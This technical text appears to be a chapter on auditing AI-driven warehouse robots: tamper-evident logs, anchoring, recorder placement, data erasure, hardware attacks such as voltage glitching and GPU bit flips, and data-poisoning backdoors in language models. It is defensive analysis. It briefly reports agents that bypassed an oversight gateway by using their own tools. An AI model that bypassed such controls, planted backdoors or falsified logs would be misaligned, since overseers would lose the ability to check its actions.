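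The root changes whenever the log grows, so a reader who kept this morning's root needs a way to check that the afternoon's log still contains the same morning entries. Suppose the morning's log had four entries and root R, and the harness then adds two entries and computes S = H(L₅ || L₆). In a common layout of the tree, the new root is R′ = H(R || S). The company sends the reader S, and she combines it with the R she kept. If the result is R′, the first four entries are unchanged, because any other four would have produced a different R. When the old entries don't fill a complete branch of the tree, she needs a few more hashes to recompute both the old root and the new one.

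Crosby and Wallach call the first kind of proof a membership proof and the second an incremental proof. Their prototype added 1,750 events per second on a single processor core, which would be enough for 175 of the example robots.

Tamper evidence requires auditing. If nobody asks for the proofs, the company can alter the log without risk of detection. It can do the same if it knows that nobody kept a particular root, since it can build a new tree from altered entries and sign its root, so somebody outside the company has to hold the old roots.

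### Anchors, witnesses and split histories

With a Merkle tree, an anchor consists of the latest root and the entry count, held outside the company's control. Suppose the robot has worked since midnight and sends an anchor every 60 seconds. The anchor from 14:00:00 contains a 32-byte root hash and an entry count of 504,000. If the company later produces a log with only 503,000 entries for that period, the count won't match the anchor. If the log has 504,000 entries but one of them has been changed, the root computed from it will differ from the anchored hash.

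The harness writes 600 entries between anchors. If the robot hits someone at 14:00:20, whoever controls the log has 40 seconds to rewrite the record of the collision before the next anchor. More frequent anchors shorten this interval. Brömme suggests anchoring high-impact events immediately and routine ones in batches. For the robot, a bumper contact or an emergency stop should trigger an immediate anchor.

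A robot in a part of the warehouse without radio coverage can't send anchors, and its unprotected period grows until it reconnects. The company could also delay anchors on purpose and blame the radio, so someone has to watch for late anchors. *Agent Flight Recorder* leaves this to external monitoring.

Even anchoring on time may not stop the company from keeping two logs. Suppose the logs are identical up to entry 504,000, but after that the insurer's log records that the camera detected a person before the collision, and the safety inspector's log omits the detection. Each log has correct links and a root that the company signed. If the insurer and the inspector check only their own copies, neither will find a fault.

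If a company shows its insurer and its inspector different histories, they can expose this by comparing the signed roots they were given. Two different signed roots for the same number of entries prove that the company kept two histories. If the roots are for different numbers of entries, the insurer and the inspector can ask for an incremental proof from the shorter log to the longer one, which the company won't be able to produce. For this reason, Crosby and Wallach's design has auditors exchange roots, or has the logger publish each root where everyone sees the same one. It assumes that at least one auditor is incorruptible.

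A witness makes this comparison routinely. It stores the last anchor, requires an incremental proof for each new one, and signs the new anchor only if the proof is correct. It sees only hashes, so it learns nothing about the people in the aisles. If there are three witnesses and readers accept only anchors signed by at least two, any two pairs of witnesses share a member, so the company can get two conflicting histories accepted only if some witness signs both.

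Certificate Transparency applies these ideas on the web. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Anyone can audit these logs or search them for certificates that an authority should not have issued. An earlier draft, IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), explains that a person who has seen a signed timestamp from a log can later demand a proof of inclusion. If the log can't supply it, that person has evidence that the log is not operating correctly.

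Robots in a fleet can also partly protect each other's logs. Schneier and Kelsey describe machines that write each other's latest hashes into their logs. If two robots do this whenever they pass in an aisle, an intruder who controls only one of them can't rewrite its earlier entries without contradicting the hash in the other's log. The company controls both robots, however, so this adds little protection against the company unless someone else owns some of the machines.

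The places where a maker could put anchors differ mainly in whom the reader has to trust.

| Place for the anchor | Whom the reader must trust | Weakness for the robot's log |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamping service | The service, to sign the correct time | It may stamp two conflicting histories without comparing them |
| Transparency log | The log's operator, or witnesses who check its roots | The parties have to agree on a log before the dispute |
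| Write-once storage | Whoever has custody of the storage | A warehouse company with custody could replace the whole device |
| Public blockchain | The participants who keep the chain running and its history fixed | Fees, and the reader must know which account posts the robot's anchors |

*Agent Flight Recorder* favours a public blockchain for disputes between organisations, because the parties don't have to agree on an intermediary in advance. At the fees it assumes, an anchor costs about $6.89 on Ethereum's main chain and about a quarter of a cent on a cheaper secondary chain. Anchoring one robot's log every minute would therefore cost about $9,900 a day on the main chain or $3.30 on the secondary one. The operator of a large fleet could combine the roots from all its robots in another Merkle tree and anchor only the top hash.

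A blockchain has a real advantage for strangers, but a warehouse company, its insurer and the robot's manufacturer can name a timestamping service or a transparency log in the contracts they already have with each other. *Agent Flight Recorder* acknowledges that these may be cheaper and simpler when the auditors are agreed beforehand, and that write-once storage is enough for a company's internal audits. It did not test the blockchain against any of these alternatives.

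An anchor proves only that an entry existed by a certain time, wherever the maker places it. Brömme notes that a compromised program could suppress the real event and anchor a harmless substitute. The order in which anchors arrive can also mislead. If two robots collide and robot A's anchor arrives first, robot A may simply have had the better radio connection, so an investigator needs sequence numbers or synchronised clocks to establish which robot moved first.

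### Why no seal can show completeness

If every tag, link and anchor is correct, the investigator can be confident that nobody has changed, removed or reordered the entries since they were anchored. This confidence depends on the hash function being secure, at least one holder of the anchors being honest, and the investigator seeing the same anchors as everyone else. She still doesn't know whether the harness recorded everything that happened.

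Zhao proves that no amount of sealing can tell her. The proof considers a claim that every action of some kind followed a policy, for example that the robot stopped after every contact with a person. It rests on these premises:

- The audited party, which includes both the AI agent and the people who run it, writes its own records and may sign them.
- It may leave out an action, but it never records an action that did not happen.
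- An independent writer, if there is one, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party can't alter those records.
- A sound rule for judging the claim never answers "supported" when the claim is false or "contradicted" when it is true.

If the robot touches nobody all day, the claim is true. If the same day had gone identically except that the robot brushed against a worker and drove on, and the harness wrote no entry for the contact, the claim would be false, but the harness would have written the same entries.

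A harness could submit identical entries on two days even though the claim under investigation is true only on the first. The hashes, tags and anchors are calculated from those entries, so they would be identical too. An investigator who has only these records must give the same answer for both days. "Supported" would be wrong about the second day and "contradicted" would be wrong about the first, so the only sound answer is "undecidable". This holds for any seal, however strong, because a seal can depend only on the entries that the harness submits.

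The argument is hard to fault if one accepts its premises. It assumes that the harness cannot invent entries, which favors the operator, since a harness that can also fabricate entries is even harder to check. A test on software agents that Zhao cites is consistent with the proof. A hash chain over a harness's own log flagged none of 28 omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

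An operator might object that its harness can't omit anything because it runs unmodified, published code that logs every contact. Attestation can provide some evidence for this. *Agent Flight Recorder* routes every action through one program and proposes, as future work, to run that program in protected hardware that can attest to its code. A verifier would then rely on a measurement of the program instead of the operator's word. An attacker with a stolen attestation key, or a path to the motors that bypasses the program, would still defeat this safeguard.

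Zhao's remedy is a second record that the audited party does not write. To refute the claim about stopping, the investigator needs only one contact in a trustworthy record and a complete record of stops that shows no matching stop. To support the claim, she needs a record that would have shown any contact without a stop. A few spot checks by an independent camera can therefore disprove the claim, but they can't prove it because they could miss such a contact.

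### Where to put the recorder

Whether such a second record exists depends on where the manufacturer puts the recorder. A recorder close to the model can capture more about why the robot moved, but a faulty model or an intruder in the harness can influence it more easily.

The worst place to record events is inside the model's own process, where the record would either be the model's own account of what it did or depend on memory that a compromised program can change. A model that drives off too early could also wrongly report that the aisle was clear. *Agent Flight Recorder* logs a model's proposed action but not its reasoning, partly because reasoning text varies between model versions.

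The harness usually writes the log, and it can record both the action the model proposed and the command the harness sent to the motors. If the robot drove too fast, the investigator can see whether the model output 1.8 m/s or the harness converted a lower speed incorrectly. A faulty model can't edit this log if it can only output movements and can't run code. An intruder who controls the harness or an operator with access to it can edit the log. The signer can also ship a harness that records every speed as lower than it was, and signed boot will accept it.

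Moving the recorder to a separate processor protects the entries it has already received. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) does something similar for software agents by placing a gateway on another computer, where the agent has no login. The gateway decides whether to allow each action and logs the decision, but it can't log actions that bypass it. In tests with two agent programs that had kept their own tools for running commands and opening files, the model used those tools and never called the gateway.

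Kodathala's strongest countermeasure is to keep all passwords on the gateway, so an agent that bypasses it can't reach anything they protect. A robot maker could do the same by having the motor controllers accept only commands that carry a tag from the separate processor. The harness could still send that processor false reasons for a movement, but it could not move the robot without leaving a record.

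The actuator bus is the wiring that carries commands to the motors, brakes and lift. A recorder connected to it receives every command sent over the bus, whether or not the harness logged it. This comes closest to the independent record that Zhao's proof requires. But the recording contains almost nothing about why a command was sent, because a command to drive at 1.8 m/s is the same whether the aisle is empty or somebody is kneeling in it. It also can't show that a brake failed to respond unless sensors report the wheel speed on the same bus. Someone with a screwdriver could remove the recorder, so its entries need anchors like those of any other log.

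A copy of the log on a remote server survives if someone steals or smashes the robot. Schneier and Kelsey point out that a machine with a fast, reliable and secure connection doesn't need their changing keys, because it can send each entry to a trusted machine immediately. Every second, the robot produces 10 entries of about 634 bytes each, or roughly 51 kilobits in total, which an ordinary wireless network can easily carry. Camera images need far more capacity, so the robot could store them locally and send only their hashes. The changing keys are still useful for entries waiting on the robot while the radio is down.

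The server's owner matters more than its location. A server owned by the warehouse company protects the log from a thief but not from the company. Even a server owned by the insurer receives only what the robot sends, so it can't ensure that the log is complete.

For the example robot, it makes sense to keep a log in the harness, record the bus commands on the safety controller, and send anchors for both logs to an outside witness. The investigator can then compare the two logs. A command on the bus with no matching entry in the harness's log suggests an omission, while an entry with no matching command suggests a made-up entry or a broken connection. Neither comparison can show whether a person was in the aisle. She needs another sensor for that, such as a camera on the warehouse ceiling, preferably one that the company doesn't control.

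### Erasing personal data

A robot that films aisles collects personal data, and the company may have to delete some of it. If the company deletes the data from entry 3, nobody can recompute h₃, and the check fails just as it would after tampering. Keeping all the data forever would avoid this but would be unfair to the workers and possibly unlawful.

The usual solution is to encrypt the data before hashing it. Schneier and Kelsey calculate their chain over the encrypted data, so a person who can't read the entries can still check the links. To erase an entry, the company destroys that entry's encryption key. The encrypted bytes remain and the hashes still match, but nobody can recover the worker's image.

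Kodathala's gateway goes further and deletes the encrypted bytes too. Its chain covers digests of the content and the gateway's decisions, so the chain can still be checked after the content is deleted. The gateway also records the erasure in the chain.

A short log entry can be recovered even after its encryption key is destroyed if the chain contains a hash of the unencrypted text. For example, if the entry is "worker 4417 in aisle 3", anyone can try all 10,000 four-digit staff numbers and see which one gives the right hash. Hashing the encrypted text instead prevents this, as does adding a long random number to the text before hashing and destroying that number along with the key.

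The company also has to destroy every key from which someone could calculate the deleted one. *Agent Flight Recorder* derives a key for each batch of entries from a master key, and a key for each entry from the batch key. Anyone with the batch key can therefore recompute a deleted entry key, and anyone with the master key can recompute the batch key. To erase one entry, the company would have to save the keys of the other batches and of the other entries in the same batch, then destroy the master key and the batch key. If a batch covers one minute of the robot's work, that means saving 599 entry keys.

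Schneier and Kelsey's scheme has a similar difficulty, since it derives each encryption key from the changing key Aᵢ. The trusted machine can recompute them all from the first key. To make one entry permanently unreadable, it would have to delete the first key, and then it could no longer check the tags. A maker who expects erasure requests should therefore generate the encryption keys separately. If each worker had one random key, deleting it would erase that person's data everywhere at once, although an image that shows two workers would need a separate rule.

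Crosby and Wallach attach attributes to the events in their tree, so a log server can delete old events under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted no others. For the robot, the rule might be to delete routine movements after a year and keep all events that involve contact.

A company could misuse erasure to destroy evidence, for example by deleting the camera images from the minute before an accident and citing the worker's privacy. The chain would still show that the entries had existed and, if the erasure was logged, when it happened, but the images would be lost. The company should not be able to destroy the decryption keys alone. If the insurer or a trustee holds a second copy and releases or destroys it only under agreed rules, the worker can have her data erased, but the company can't erase it to keep it from an investigator.

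## Laboratory attacks on boot checks and on running memory

Signed boot protects the warehouse robot only if the chip carries out the signature check and the approved software stays unchanged in memory. Researchers have broken both assumptions on commercial hardware, including Tesla's driving computers and the Nvidia modules in many robots. A laboratory attack proves that a guarantee can fail under certain conditions, but not how often it fails in use, because the researchers pick the target and may spend months on it.

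### Making a chip skip the check

A processor works reliably only within a certain range of supply voltages. If the voltage briefly drops below this range, the processor may compute a wrong value or skip an instruction. Causing such a drop on purpose is called voltage glitching. A signature check typically ends with an instruction that sends the processor to an error routine if the signature is invalid. If the processor skips this instruction, it runs the unsigned software, so the attacker doesn't have to forge a signature.

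*The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on Nvidia's Tegra X2, a chip that Tesla used in an earlier driving computer and Mercedes-Benz in its dashboard system. The team had physical access to a development board and used cheap, readily available equipment. The chip's read-only memory contains a hidden loader that Nvidia uses for testing and disables before sale. The team switched it back on with a voltage glitch. The loader runs unsigned programs with the highest privileges, so they could read out the chip's first boot program and the keys that decrypt later stages.

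The first success came after about eight hours of automated attempts. Once the team knew when to interfere, it could repeat the attack in less than ten seconds, and usually less than two. An attacker could work out the timing beforehand at home, on a second-hand robot of the same model.

A glitch changes nothing permanently, so the chip checks signatures properly at its next start. To keep running unsigned software after a restart, an attacker has to leave a small circuit in the robot that repeats the glitch at every start. Bittner and colleagues consider this feasible because hackers have already built such an implant for a games console. Fitting one in an aisle in fifteen minutes would be difficult, but the warehouse company can take as long as it wants with its own robots.

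Bittner and colleagues say that firmware updates cannot easily prevent the attack. Nvidia confirmed the weakness and told them that all its newer Tegra chips contain countermeasures.

Tesla later replaced the Nvidia chip with its own design, and a team from the Technical University of Berlin attacked that too. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2024) describes the work on Tesla's Hardware 3, which the team presented in December 2023. The researchers used the computer from a recent car and built their own glitching equipment, which took several months to tune. They made the computer start a recovery version of Linux that allowed remote login, and read out Tesla's software and users' data, including video from the car. They could not read some of the data because it was encrypted.

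Keysight finds it surprising that the chip had no protection against such faults and thinks any professional hardware laboratory could repeat the attack. Keysight sells test equipment, so it has an interest in saying this, but results on Tesla's next computer, Hardware 4, support its view. Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues report in *Glitching AP4* that mostly the same attack worked there and that they met no new countermeasures, although they had to remove more components from the circuit board.

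On one Hardware 4 chip on a modified board, 292 of 60,083 attempts succeeded, or about one in 206. The equipment made 33 attempts a second, so a success took six seconds on average. If the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − 1/206)ⁿ, which reaches 95% after about 615 attempts, or 18 seconds. A failure rate of 99.5% therefore offers little protection when the attacker can restart the chip without limit. These results do not show how many Teslas have been tampered with.

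The team's motives were partly sympathetic. In the abstract for their 2023 talk, published by the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club (CCC), the researchers complain that Tesla's security also keeps outsiders from camera recordings that could help crash investigations. An investigator of a robot accident might use the same method to read a log the manufacturer won't release, but the attack would give her full control of the computer, so the other side could accuse her of changing the log. Anchors from before the attack would help her answer that accusation.

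### Stolen keys and false attestations

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the private key that signs it. Tesla's computer uses a somewhat similar key to prove its identity to Tesla's servers, and Kühnapfel and colleagues extracted that key from Hardware 4. If an attacker stole a robot's attestation key in the same way, they could sign a list of good hashes on a laptop. The verifier's random number wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker could sign that too.

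They also obtained the key that protects Tesla's encrypted model weights. In Tesla's design, the chip decrypts the weights only in its AI processor's secure memory, but the key passes through another processor's memory on the way there. The slides list the weights as intellectual property at risk and mention that outside access helps people look for inputs that fool the model. An attack on boot security can thus make it easier to attack the model later with hostile inputs, even if nobody changes the weights.

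The chip's deepest keys seem to have stayed secret. Kühnapfel and colleagues recommend keeping keys in hardware slots, where the encryption circuit can use them but software can't read them. This works only if every path through the start-up code blocks software from reading the keys. Bittner and colleagues got important keys from the Tegra X2 because its hidden test loader left them readable.

### Mistakes in the boot code

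Boot code can also contain ordinary programming mistakes, and those in read-only memory are permanent.

CCC's *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain* announces a talk about a flaw in the secure boot process of Nvidia's Tegra X2 chip. The speaker became interested in mid-2024 because Magic Leap had shut down the servers its headsets needed. The speaker used a fault attack to read the boot program from a development kit, then found the flaw in the program's USB recovery mode. It gives an attacker the highest privileges on every Tegra X2, and an attacker can also use it on Tesla's driving hardware. Red Hot Cyber points out that Nvidia can't fix the flaw with a software update.

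A difficult laboratory attack can reveal a flaw that others can exploit without a laboratory. In this case, one person needed fault-injection equipment to read the code, but exploiting the flaw this revealed requires only access to a USB connection. For a robot with this chip, the remaining remedies are to replace the computer or make the connection hard to reach.

Mistakes in later stages are easier to fix. Kaiser's *Security Advisory* describes one that the security company ONEKEY found in Nvidia's Jetson Xavier, Orin and Thor modules, which manufacturers use in robots, drones and industrial machines. Someone with physical access could take full control early in the start-up and obtain the key to the encrypted disk. If a robot stored its model weights on that disk and protected them only with encryption, the attacker could then replace them. Signed boot did not prevent this because the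 faulty script was part of Nvidia's trusted code.

ONEKEY reported the flaw to Nvidia in May 2026 and published it in September. By then Nvidia had released fixes for every major branch of the software except one, which runs only on the T5000 and T4000 modules. If owners can't update immediately, Kaiser recommends blocking access to the start-up settings.

The same product family had earlier flaws of this kind. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-0148* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's list, describes a way to load untrusted code through a recovery mode, and heise online's *AI platforms* reported that updates were available. NVD's *CVE-2026-24154* (2026), an entry in the US vulnerability database, records another flaw in the same start-up stage as Kaiser's. All three flaws require physical access. They were published within nineteen months, so a maker should expect more and raise the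 version counter with each fix.

### Processors that start without a check

The robot's computer contains several smaller processors, each with its own firmware. Signed boot can check the main processor's software thoroughly and still leave one of these unchecked.

Arm's Mali graphics processors, which are common in phones, contain a microcontroller that schedules work and manages access to memory. Hasan (2025), in *FAARM*, explains that the operating system's driver loads this microcontroller's firmware from an ordinary file without checking a signature. The MOLE attack, which Hasan summarises, exploits this by loading hostile firmware. The attacker needs control of the kernel but not physical access to the device. The firmware can copy data from the graphics processor's protected memory at more than 40 MB per second, enough to steal the example robot's weights in about three and a half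 minutes. It can also change the model's results, for example by causing it to misclassify an object, with hardly any effect on speed.

A sealed image stops an outsider from replacing the firmware file on the storage chip, but an intruder who controls the running kernel can send the microcontroller different firmware. Such an intruder can already do a lot of damage to the robot, including replacing the harness, so MOLE matters most to makers who put a model in protected memory to keep it safe even if the kernel is compromised.

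Hasan's defence, FAARM, moves firmware loading to the secure monitor, the most privileged software on an Arm processor. The monitor verifies the manufacturer's signature on the firmware, compares its version number with the last accepted one, and locks the memory so that nobody can change the firmware between the check and its use. Hasan's rule requires the version number to be "greater than" the last accepted one. Taken literally, this would make a device reject its current firmware at the next start, so a real product would also have to accept an equal number.

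A check took 1.34 milliseconds on average, which would be negligible even in a vehicle controller that has 50 milliseconds to start. However, Hasan measured this in a software emulation on Google's cloud service, not on a Mali processor. The emulation supports the logic of the design but is weak evidence of its speed in a robot. FAARM assumes that the attacker has no physical access and can't compromise the secure monitor. A glitch that skips the monitor's signature check would defeat FAARM.

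### Flipping bits in a running model

A program can change the weights after a clean start even if it has no permission to write to them. Working memory stores each bit as a tiny electric charge. If a program accesses one row of memory cells rapidly enough, charge leaks in the neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. Researchers call this Rowhammer and have known about it in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade.

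Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to demonstrate Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby rows, on a separate graphics card. They used an Nvidia A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of memory, and left its error correction off. The attacker needed no physical access, only ordinary user rights to run programs on the card while another user's model was on it. The attack flipped eight bits across the four sections of memory they tested.

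Flipping just eight bits out of several hundred billion can do harm because the effect of a flip depends on the bit's position. The models in the experiment stored each weight as a 16-bit number, with one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. Changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶ = 65,536, so a weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277. A weight that large can overwhelm everything else the model computes. A flip in the fraction changes the weight by less than a factor of two.

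The table gives the accuracy of five image-recognition models before and after a single flip.

| Model | Before | After a flip in the top exponent bit | After a flip in the fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.64% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.20% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.84% |

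The models choose among 1,000 kinds of object, so random guessing would achieve an accuracy of 0.1%. These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, each on a different weight, but with the flip in the table's third column, eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99% of the models' accuracy on average. For models with 32-bit weights, the team found no flip in the position that does this damage.

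On the example robot, neither signed boot nor an attestation would reveal such a flip, because the weights were intact when the kernel checked them.

A Rowhammer attacker needs to run a program on the same graphics processor as the model. An intruder who controls the harness doesn't need Rowhammer, because they can rewrite the weights directly. The danger is greater if the robot runs third-party software beside the model, such as an add-on that counts stock. A model that guesses at random would probably drive so badly that staff would notice quickly. A change that affects only the robot's behavior around people in orange vests would be harder to spot. Earlier researchers have planted hidden faults in models by flipping bits, but the GPUHammer experiments tested only loss of accuracy in image classifiers.

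The same attack flipped no bits on two other Nvidia processors, the A100 and the RTX 3080. Kühnapfel and colleagues list GDDR6, the type of memory in the A6000, among the components of Tesla's Hardware 4, but that alone doesn't show that Tesla's computer is vulnerable.

Nvidia's main advice was to turn on error correction. The A6000 appears to store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, which lets it correct one flipped bit and detect two. Three flips can look like one correctable error, in which case the card changes a fourth bit and continues with the wrong values.

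*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stronger attack. With error correction off, it caused 114,488 bit flips per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. With error correction on, it caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct, and one that it did not detect. Each detected error stops every program on the card and forces a reset. These errors occurred about once an hour, so a robot with this card would repeatedly lose its model, possibly in the middle of a movement, and the safety controller would have to stop the robot.

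The team also used the errors to take over the whole computer from an ordinary user account. Preparation took four days and the attack less than two minutes. The single unnoticed error was enough. The detected errors also worked, but only if the computer had a common memory protection switched off. The GPUThor tests did not measure whether a model loses accuracy with error correction on, but an attacker who controls the computer can change the weights without flipping any more bits.

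GPUThor worked on all four cards the team tested from one Nvidia generation, but not on the newer cards or other memory types the team tried. The team told Nvidia in April 2026 and kept the work secret until late August at the company's request.

### What the defences cost

Error correction is still worth having. In the GPUHammer work, Lin and colleagues found that it slowed AI programs by 3% to 10% and took up about 6.5% of the memory, or roughly half a gigabyte for the robot's weights. With error correction off, GPUThor caused about 57,000 flips in four sections of an A6000's memory, all of them silent. In the test with it on, only one silent error got through. Error correction therefore protects a model's accuracy very well, but does little to stop an attacker who needs only one error to take control. Stronger codes would use more memory and slow programs further, but nobody has yet established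 by how much on graphics cards.

The card also counts the errors it corrects, and a sudden rise can be a sign of an attack. The GPUThor team found that this counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops rising, so a monitoring program has to react early.

The harness could also rehash the weights while the robot works. It would have to hash the copy in working memory that the model is using, since a bit flipped there doesn't change the file on the storage chip. At 1 GB per second, a full pass over 8 GiB takes 8.6 seconds. If the check is limited to 5% of that speed to avoid slowing the model, a pass takes nearly three minutes. The robot would then drive with a damaged weight for about a minute and a half on average before the check found it. At the speed Dafoe and colleagues measured on a Raspberry Pi, a pass would take 22 minutes. Their system checks only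 for hostile software saved to permanent storage, so it would miss a flipped bit in working memory.

A faster check could look for weights outside the normal range. If no genuine weight is larger than 10, a weight of 3,277 is wrong. This would catch the bit flips that ruined the image classifiers but not a small, carefully chosen change.

The start-up code can check each signature twice to make glitching harder. If one glitch in 206 succeeds and the two checks fail independently, both fail in about one attempt in 42,000. At the Hardware 4 experiment's rate of attempts, the average time to a success would rise from six seconds to 21 minutes, and a third check would raise it to three days. The gain is probably smaller in practice, because an attacker can learn the best moment to glitch each check separately. Bittner and colleagues cite earlier work that used several glitches in a row against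 a common microcontroller. They also found most of the recommended software countermeasures in leaked code for a later version of the Tegra X1, but not in the X2, so Nvidia evidently knew about them.

Chip makers can add circuits that detect a sudden change in voltage and shut the chip down. Nvidia has patented one in which separately powered parts of a chip monitor each other. The detector may miss glitches of certain shapes, and an attacker can cause faults with electromagnetic pulses instead. For chips already in use, Nvidia suggested covering the sensitive wiring with tough resin or metal. This slows an attacker down, but someone who only wants to break into one device can move the chip to their own board. Bittner and colleagues give no measured costs for any of these measures.

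An enclosure around the whole computer makes physical access harder. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, distinguish two kinds in a proposal for monitoring AI chips in data centres. A tamper-evident enclosure shows afterwards that someone opened it, while a tamper-responding one permanently disables the chip before the intruder can extract keys or bypass the controls. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an added cost of 1% to 2% would typically be acceptable, or 5% where regulations require it, but these are rough targets for a design that nobody has yet built at scale.

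An enclosure that destroys the computer when it detects tampering would suit a warehouse robot badly, because collisions and repairs could set off false alarms. Mistakes with a tamper-evident enclosure do less harm, but it deters nobody unless someone inspects it. If the warehouse company does the inspecting, it may catch a thief or a dishonest repair contractor, but the enclosure won't restrain the company itself. For that, the insurer or the manufacturer would have to send its own inspector and keep a record of what each seal looked like when it was new.

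## Experiments with faulty models and false agent logs

The attacks on boot checks and working memory made a device run something its signer never approved. An attacker who can influence a model's training data can instead introduce a fault that the manufacturer will sign along with the rest of the model. Logs have a similar weakness, since a harness can seal a false entry as easily as a true one. Researchers have tested both weaknesses, mostly on language models and coding agents.

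### Faults planted in training data

In data poisoning, an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. The attacker often wants to create a backdoor, a fault that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Large language models learn from text on the public web, where anyone can publish.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker can poison a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) with only 250 documents, which contain about 420,000 tokens. Researchers had previously assumed that the attacker needed to control a certain share of the training data. A share of 0.1%, for example, would be 260 million tokens.

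A team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights and were trained on about 20 tokens per weight. The team also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. It scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and trained three models for each combination.

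Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The team measured this by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

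The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. These models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones, but the extra text did not protect them. The example robot's model, with about 4.3 billion weights, is within the range of sizes tested. Writing 250 web pages is easy, though getting a particular company to train on them may be harder.

The result also held when the trigger made the text switch from English to German instead of producing gibberish. The team continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights, using examples of this switch, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. A similar-looking phrase did not set off the switch, so a tester who came close to the trigger would still see normal behaviour.

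Souly and colleagues also retrained a finished model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to refuse harmful requests except after a trigger, and found the same pattern. This experiment is the closest to how a robot maker might adapt a finished model with recordings from warehouses. Outside contractors often collect data for such retraining. The team warns that an attacker could infiltrate these contractors, but adds that researchers have studied this less than the manipulation of web pages.

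More training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor, and how much it weakened depended on how the team had inserted it. The team made only three such comparisons and draws no general rule from them, so a manufacturer can't count on later training to remove a backdoor.

None of these models controlled a machine. A backdoor that made a robot ignore people in orange vests would have to connect an image with a movement, which might take more or fewer examples than these models needed.

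### Why every signature check passes

Suppose the robot's manufacturer unknowingly trains such a backdoor into the model. The manufacturer tests the model in a thousand simulated aisles, none of which contains the trigger. The model passes, so the signer signs it. Signed boot and attestation then accept the poisoned model because its hash matches the approved one.

Signed boot would preserve the backdoor. If a technician repaired the weights on one robot, they would no longer match the signed hash and the robot would reject them, so only the signer can release a repaired model.

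Signing the training data doesn't solve the problem either. A signature can prove that nobody has changed the data since the company collected it, but the poisoned pages were already there.

Signatures become useful once somebody discovers the backdoor. The manufacturer can use the hash to find every robot with the affected weights, sign a replacement, and raise the version counter so that no robot can return to the old model. But someone will probably discover the backdoor by noticing that several robots made the same strange movement in similar circumstances, which requires accurate logs of both the movements and the circumstances.

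### What seals detect

*Agent Flight Recorder* reports tests of four kinds of tampering on a simulated log of 10,000 events. The team tampered with the log at ten places, including the last two entries, and ran the checking program each time. The table gives the number of detections out of ten.

| Tampering | Plain hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and outside anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
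| Editing an entry | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Deleting an entry | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Swapping entries | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Keeping two histories | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The plain chain missed only changes to the final entry, which has no successor to store its hash. A random error in one entry would therefore go undetected about once in 10,000 times. But someone trying to hide a collision that has just happened will change the final entry, and will succeed every time. The Merkle trees detected these changes too, because the program had already computed a tree over each batch of 100 entries.

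To test split histories, the team recorded a second version of the log that diverged from the first partway through. Each version was valid on its own, and the team could detect the second only by comparing it with the first version's anchors.

The example robot would spend about half a millisecond of each second on logging at the prototype's median of 48 microseconds per entry. Roughly one event in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds, because the program was preparing and signing an anchor. A harness that waited for this could delay a movement, so it should sign anchors in the background. The team made all these measurements on simulated events, except for 38 events from a real coding agent.

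A perfect detection rate can mean less than it seems to. Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, describes a log of people's decisions about whether a halted AI agent may continue. Each entry has a tag computed with a secret key. Fernandez tampered with ten-entry logs in five ways, 100 times each:

- changing a value in a middle entry
- deleting the middle entry
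- swapping the first two entries
- replacing a tag with random characters
- forging the first entry's tag and copying it into the second entry, so that the two appeared to match.

The checking program detected all 500 attempts to alter the log. The attacker did not have the secret key, and a proof in *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) explains why the attempts failed. Suppose the program accepts an altered log, and consider the first entry that differs from the genuine log. Everything before it is unchanged, including the previous tag. The program uses the key to compute the tag for the altered entry, and accepts the log only if the attacker supplied the same tag. The attacker must therefore have produced a valid tag for an entry that the harness never tagged, which nobody can feasibly do without the key.

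A guess at a 256-bit tag succeeds with probability 1 in 2²⁵⁶, so five million trials would have given the same result as 500. The test could have failed only if the program had a bug, such as skipping the first entry. Such bugs are worth looking for, but a score of 100% doesn't show whether the program would detect tampering by an intruder who has taken the key from the harness's memory. The five methods also didn't include cutting off the end of the log, which the proof can rule out only with a stored entry count.

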